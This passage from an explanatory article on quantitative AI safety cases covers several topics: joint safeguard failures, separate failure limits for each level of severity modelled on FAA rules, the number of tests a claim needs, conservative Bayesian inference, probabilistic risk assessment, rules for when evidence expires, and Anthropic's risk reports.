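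Evaluators should report results separately for each condition and run extra tests in the severe ones. Testing the two safeguards on ten random cases has only an 18% chance of revealing a joint failure, compared with 99% for ten hard cases.

Testing each safeguard separately in each condition and multiplying the failure rates within conditions is better than multiplying the overall rates, but it can still underestimate how often both fail. Suppose each safeguard fails in 32% of one half of the hard cases and 92% of the other half. Each still fails in 62% of hard cases, but both fail in 47% of them, not the 38% found by multiplying 62% by 62%. The true joint failure rate will usually be higher than the figure from multiplying within conditions, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators treat that figure as a limit on what a developer can claim.

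Measuring the combined result directly can also give a tighter estimate if there is enough data. In Li's study, a direct audit of the two-step chain gave an average upper bound of 8.6% on the chance that at least one step failed, compared with 9.9% from combining separate bounds for the steps and their overlap. With roughly a tenth as many cases, the direct audit's bound was 12.4%.

With three or more safeguards, testing them in pairs isn't enough to show how often they all fail together. Li gives an example with three components that each fail half the time, where every pair fails together 27% of the time. All three could then fail together in 4% of cases or in 27%. Testers can tell which only by recording the results of all three on the same cases.

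## What a safety case has to show

A developer with good estimates of failure rates, severity and safeguards still has to argue that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the four main parts of a safety case. The *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "this chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most one in 1,000 medical emergencies". The *evidence* is whatever supports the claim, such as test results. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test emergencies resemble real ones. The *context* is the use the claim applies to, including who the users are and which tools and safeguards the system has.

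Engineers developed safety cases for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, which they build to detailed specifications. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company building on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. If errors on harder tasks also tend to be more harmful, all four parts of the safety case have to distinguish between conditions.

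### A limit for each level of severity

A claim that a system fails in at most 1% of cases would still be true if every failure happened in a crisis. A better claim sets a separate limit for each level of severity, as aviation regulators do. The US Federal Aviation Administration gives these limits for large aircraft in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
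|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

When engineers classify a failure, they have to consider the phase of flight, bad weather and other adverse conditions, so they can't call it minor just because it would be minor in good conditions.

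A developer could do something similar for the hypothetical AI system that handles routine cases, demanding cases and crises. Suppose each of these three conditions may contribute at most 0.01 units of expected harm per case, averaged over all use. Dividing 0.01 by the severity of a failure in one condition gives the highest acceptable rate of such failures across all use. Dividing that rate by the condition's share of use gives the highest acceptable failure rate within the condition.

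| Condition | Share of use | Severity | Limit, as a share of all cases | Limit within the condition | Uneven system's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Demanding | 9% | 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Crisis | 1% | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 30% |

The uneven system is 98.35% accurate, but it meets only the routine limit. In crises, it fails 300 times as often as allowed.

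Somebody still has to choose the severity levels and decide how much harm to accept at each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI developers have no such standard.

Engineers also have to convert a limit for the whole system into a requirement for the model inside it. Pai (2025) does this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for an aircraft system that uses a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs at airports. The system's alert backs up the pilot, so a malfunction counts as minor. After allowing for other causes of malfunction, Pai requires the detector to miss a sign in fewer than two in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images and has to find the sign in at least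 six. If errors on different images are independent, the network can miss the sign in 10% of images and still meet the limit.

Correlated errors could make that requirement far too weak. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in fog, and the network misses the sign in 90% of images in fog and 9% of images otherwise. It still misses slightly fewer than 10% of images overall. But the detector will fail to confirm almost every sign in fog, or about 1% of all signs, which is 50 times the limit.

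### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a new system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, and the tests have the same mix of cases as real use. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.1%. The bounds for the separate conditions are much less even:

| Condition | Tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2,700 | 0.11% | 1.11% |
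| Demanding | 270 | 1.10% | 1.11% |
| Crisis | 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

The tests are enough for routine cases and just enough for demanding ones. In crises, the system could be failing 95 times as often as the limit allows. To bring the crisis bound down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 crisis tests without a failure. A representative sample would need about 300,000 cases to include that many.

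If the developer publishes only the overall result, a cautious reader should assume all the remaining failures occur in the worst condition. A 0.1% failure rate overall could mean a 10% failure rate in crises, with an expected harm of 1 unit per case. A reader who assumed failures were equally likely in every condition would calculate a worst case of 0.012 units, about 85 times less. Publishing the breakdown barely lowers the upper bound on the crisis failure rate, but it shows that 30 crisis tests are too few.

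Changing the mix of tests while keeping the total the same helps much more. With 1,000 clean tests in each condition, the crisis bound falls to 0.3% and the upper bound on expected harm to 0.03 units per case.

Setting several limits raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. Each 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so with three bounds that chance could be as high as 15%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all three together can use about 98.3% confidence for each, which raises the number of clean crisis tests needed from about 3,000 to about 4,100.

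R-BED, Srivastava's proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires the developer to fix the acceptable rate before testing. The evidence supports a claim only if the upper bound is no higher than that rate. Here the crisis claim would be "unresolved", even though the system has never failed a test. R-BED's authorization rules don't allow unrestricted deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

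### Adding evidence from before the tests

For very low failure rates, testing alone can take too long. The RAND Corporation calculated that a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But engineers know something about a car before it reaches the road, such as whether it has a simple, well-verified backup system that can bring it to a safe stop.

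Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult. When testing produces few or no failures, details of the prior that the assessor filled in for mathematical convenience can determine the answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* so that the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior. The assessor states only the probability θ that the car's failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and a minimum failure rate that no car could beat because of hazards such as a burst tyre. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the failure rate is at most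 *p*.

An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), proves how to find it. The proof divides the possible failure rates into those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the claim, and those that violate the claim. One rate can stand in for each group without changing the result. Moving all of the middle group's probability to the rates that violate the claim lowers the confidence. The last step is to choose the two remaining rates so that the test results distinguish between them as little as possible. If there have been no failures, these rates are ε, which only just meets the goal, and *p*, which only just violates the claim.

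After *n* miles without a failure, the guaranteed confidence is therefore

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of miles needed to reach confidence *c* gives, for small rates,

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − *c*)θ)] ÷ (*p* − ε)

Suppose the goal is for a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, but the safety case claims only that it is at least as safe. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure of the claim. If the assessor starts out only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND figure.

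The same formula works for the crisis claim. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the engineers aimed for 0.001%. A developer who is 90% sure of having met that goal needs about 750 clean crisis tests, one who is 50% sure needs about 3,000, and one who is 10% sure needs about 5,200. A strong prior can eliminate most of the testing, but the developer has to justify it. A developer who starts out 95% sure needs no tests, because the prior alone gives the required confidence.

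Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be safe. This is easier for a simple backup system than for a neural network, and according to the 2019 paper, justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem. With only these prior beliefs, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

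Conservative inference requires many more miles when failures occur. In one example with 43 deaths, supporting a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the RAND approach and about 79 billion with conservative inference and a 90% prior.

The published calculations use one failure rate for all driving, and the 2019 paper leaves extra testing in difficult conditions for future work. But the 2020 paper considers a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that the car is no less safe in the second city, it needs no more testing. It needs another 19 million clean miles there if the assessor is 99% sure, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure.

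Good results on routine cases support the claim that a system is safe in crises only if the developer has reason to believe that it is no more likely to fail in crises than in routine cases. That belief is false if cases get harder as they become more severe. The developer should therefore state a separate prior for the failure rate in crises and update it with the results of crisis tests.

### Confidence when claims are related

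A safety case usually depends on several claims. Barrett and colleagues examined part of a template for arguing that an AI system doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk, in which the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do this, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more days, and the company must shut off access within another day. For illustration, the team assigned probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to these claims, based on their evidence, and added four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven probabilities gave an overall confidence of 20%. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven.

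Multiplying the claims' probabilities is valid only if the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that they probably aren't, since the same staff, budget and research may support the monitoring, the update and the shutdown.

The team also tried adding up the claims' chances of being false. If each of seven claims has a 0.7% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is no more than 4.9%, so the overall confidence is at least 95.1%. This holds even if the claims aren't independent, because the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The paper nevertheless lists independence as an assumption of this method too.

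Multiplying the confidence in each claim gives too low a figure if the claims tend to be true together. With 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims, the confidence that all seven are true is between 95.1% and 99.3%.

Two separate arguments for the same claim are like two safeguards. Multiplying their chances of failure understates the risk if they share a weakness, such as relying on the same estimate of how common crises are or using the same model to grade the answers. For a similar problem in aircraft, the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent, and it doesn't allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe.

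Overall confidence also doesn't show how bad things could be if the case is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that the system fails in 0.1% of crises, but there is a 5% chance that the tests left out a common kind of crisis and the real rate is 30%. The expected crisis failure rate is then about 1.6%, 16 times the 0.1% limit. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that the least favourable prior for a confidence level is not the least favourable one for an expected failure rate, and that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

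### When the evidence falls short

A developer with only 30 crisis tests, all passed, could exclude crises from the permitted use. The system would then need a detector that recognizes crises and directs people elsewhere, because people in a crisis will still ask for help even if the terms of service exclude it. If the model fails in 30% of crises, the detector must miss no more than one in 300 to keep failures within the 0.1% limit. Showing this requires testing the detector on about 900 crises without a miss.

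That calculation assumes that the crises the detector misses are no harder for the model than the rest. If the model would fail in all the missed crises, the detector can miss at most one in 1,000, and the developer needs about 3,000 crises to test the detector. Exclusion therefore reduces testing only if the developer has evidence about how the model handles crises that are hard to recognize. People who get no answer also need another source of help.

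Another option is to make failures less severe. R-BED sorts an agent's actions into four classes, from those with no outside effect to those that nobody can reverse, and the developer chooses the lowest class that requires a person's approval. Suppose a 24-hour delay on large payments reduces the severity of a crisis failure from 1,000 to 10, the same as a failure in a demanding case. If crises and demanding cases then share a failure limit of 0.1% of all cases, the original 3,000 tests are just enough. They included 300 such cases, so the upper bound on failures is 0.99% of these cases, or 0.099% of all cases.

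This works for payments because someone can cancel them, but it won't work for a chatbot that tells a stroke patient to wait until morning. Restricting a system to a small share of cases isn't a substitute either. Srivastava points out that a pilot covering 5% of customer-support tickets limits the scale of the harm but doesn't block what causes it.

The developer can also hand crises over to people, but has to show that those people can handle them. If the model fails in 30% of crises, reviewers can let through only one in 300 of those failures. For aircraft, the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that a warning appears in the relevant conditions, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so manufacturers rely on specialists' reviews, supported where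 necessary by simulator or flight tests. The FAA also classes a failure as hazardous if it leaves the crew too overloaded to do their tasks reliably, so a handover that overwhelms the people taking over can make the failure more severe.

Srivastava would give credit for human oversight only after someone has planted errors and measured how many the reviewers catch at a realistic workload. The workload matters because crises may happen at the same time, for example during a heatwave or a cyberattack. Reviewers who can't block or reverse an action don't provide a safeguard.

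Finally, the developer can collect more evidence about crises. For a chatbot, this is probably the best place to start, since 3,000 crisis conversations are far easier to grade than 300,000 representative ones. The conversations have to cover genuinely different crises and be checked for how closely they resemble real ones. If the tests show that the system fails often in crises, more evidence won't be enough, and the developer will have to improve the model, make its failures less severe or keep it out of crises.

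### Probabilistic risk assessment

For some harms, such as a large cyberattack, a developer can't run thousands of realistic tests. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use *probabilistic risk assessment*. They trace the steps from an initial fault to a disaster, and estimate how likely each step is and how severe the outcome would be.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this for general-purpose AI. Assessors consider how a system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools could each lead to harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines their estimates into a report card. The team warns that AI is harder to assess than a power grid because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't consider.

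Because data are scarce, the assessors choose broad bands instead of exact probabilities. A band might cover a tenfold range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the damage estimate also spans a tenfold range, say $10 million to $100 million, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. That range is too wide for close decisions, but assessors can still use it to tell a minor risk from a major one.

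Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for more specific figures. In their six-step method, modellers choose representative scenarios, break each one into measurable factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then select indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how much an AI system with those scores would change each factor, and combine the results. For cyberattacks, the factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Experts give a range for each factor, and a computer simulates many combinations of values to estimate, for example, the chance that annual damage will exceed a billion dollars.

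Here too, the result depends on whether the factors rise together. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to be half its average or one and a half times its average. If they are independent, the expected damage is the product of the averages. If all four are high together or low together, the expected damage is about 2.6 times that product. An AI system that makes attacks easier might well attract more attackers and increase the damage, so modellers should ask experts about the factors jointly.

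Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to check such models against. They believe combining estimates by simulation still allows high confidence in the overall result. But a simulation can only carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result, and can't correct a missing scenario or a mistake the experts share.

### Evidence that expires

A safety case can become wrong even if the model doesn't change. A system that fails in 0.1% of crises might just meet the overall limit for crisis failures when crises make up 1% of use. If crises rise to 3% of use, the system will have three times as many crisis failures as the limit allows. The stated context therefore has to include the mix of situations the system handles, and the developer has to say how large a change in that mix would require a new safety case.

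R-BED includes a more general system for keeping evidence up to date. Each piece of evidence has a record of the exact configuration that the developer tested, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. The record also has a review date, may have an expiry date, and lists the components on which the evidence depends. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how important the component is to the evidence:

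| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

If a major model update invalidates the crisis tests, the crisis claim becomes unresolved again, and whoever authorized the system has to review that decision. If a record lists no dependencies, all but very small changes require a retest. An authorization can't last longer than the evidence it depends on, and Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 days for the highest-risk uses.

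These rules are sensible because they don't make the developer repeat every test after every update. But they don't track whether many very small changes add up to a large one, as Srivastava acknowledges. The table also covers only changes in components, so the developer has to add a separate trigger for changes in who uses the system and for what.

Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. Its worked example uses an invented customer-service agent and invented results. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that teams can maintain the records at an acceptable cost.

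### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic makes a similar kind of argument in its risk reports. In February 2026, it released the first report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report assesses several categories of catastrophic risk, given the capabilities of Anthropic's models and the safeguards in place. A new edition appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages.

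Concentrating on catastrophic risks meets one of the requirements above, because good performance on everyday tasks can't offset a catastrophic failure. But the headline ratings are given in words, not numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

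A rating can also stay the same when the context changes. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic still rated overall alignment risk "low", but said the general release of Claude Fable 5 had created new pathways to harm. The additional risk may have been small, but a one-word rating is too coarse to show it.

The August edition disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised the risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap lasted longer than the usual interval between reports, so periodic reviews alone may miss this kind of problem. To keep its evidence about safeguards up to date, a developer needs to test continuously whether each safeguard is running and still works.

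According to the same post, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have *saturated*, meaning models now do so well on them that the tests no longer show how capable the models are. The company kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with less confidence. Lowering the stated confidence is a reasonable way to report weaker evidence, but a safety case with explicit limits would also have to specify how weak the evidence can become before it no longer supports the claim.

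### Do the numbers give false precision?

Critics can reasonably object that a limit of 0.1% looks like a measurement but depends on guesses about severity, how often crises occur and how much harm is acceptable. An executive may remember the number and forget the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues, who share some of this concern, found it hard to estimate confidence numerically. They note that adding well-supported steps to a safety case can lower its calculated confidence even if the case has become more thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method Barrett's team used, advise caution with absolute figures and recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

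Murray and colleagues reply that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber damage tenfold and nothing visible happens, people can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to check. Numbers also show where experts disagree and let regulators compare a risk with a fixed limit.

This reply is strongest for failures that happen often enough to be counted. A few thousand tests can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. Such a rate would show up within weeks or months in a service that handles 100 million messages a day, but only after the failures had occurred. The risk of a one-off catastrophe can't be measured even this way.

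Developers can avoid much of the false precision by separating what they counted from what they judged. "No failures in 30 crisis tests" is a count, and the 9.5% bound follows from it if the tests are independent and representative. A severity of 1,000 is a judgement, so the developer should give a range and say whether the decision changes within it. In this example, 30 tests would still be far too few even if a crisis failure were only 100 times as bad as a routine one, because the limit would then be 1% of crises.

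The FAA also describes its probability limits as a supplement to engineering judgement, and says that meeting them may not be enough to show that a design complies. Its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely. A similar rule for AI agents could require that no single wrong output can trigger an irreversible, severe action, whatever the measured failure rate.
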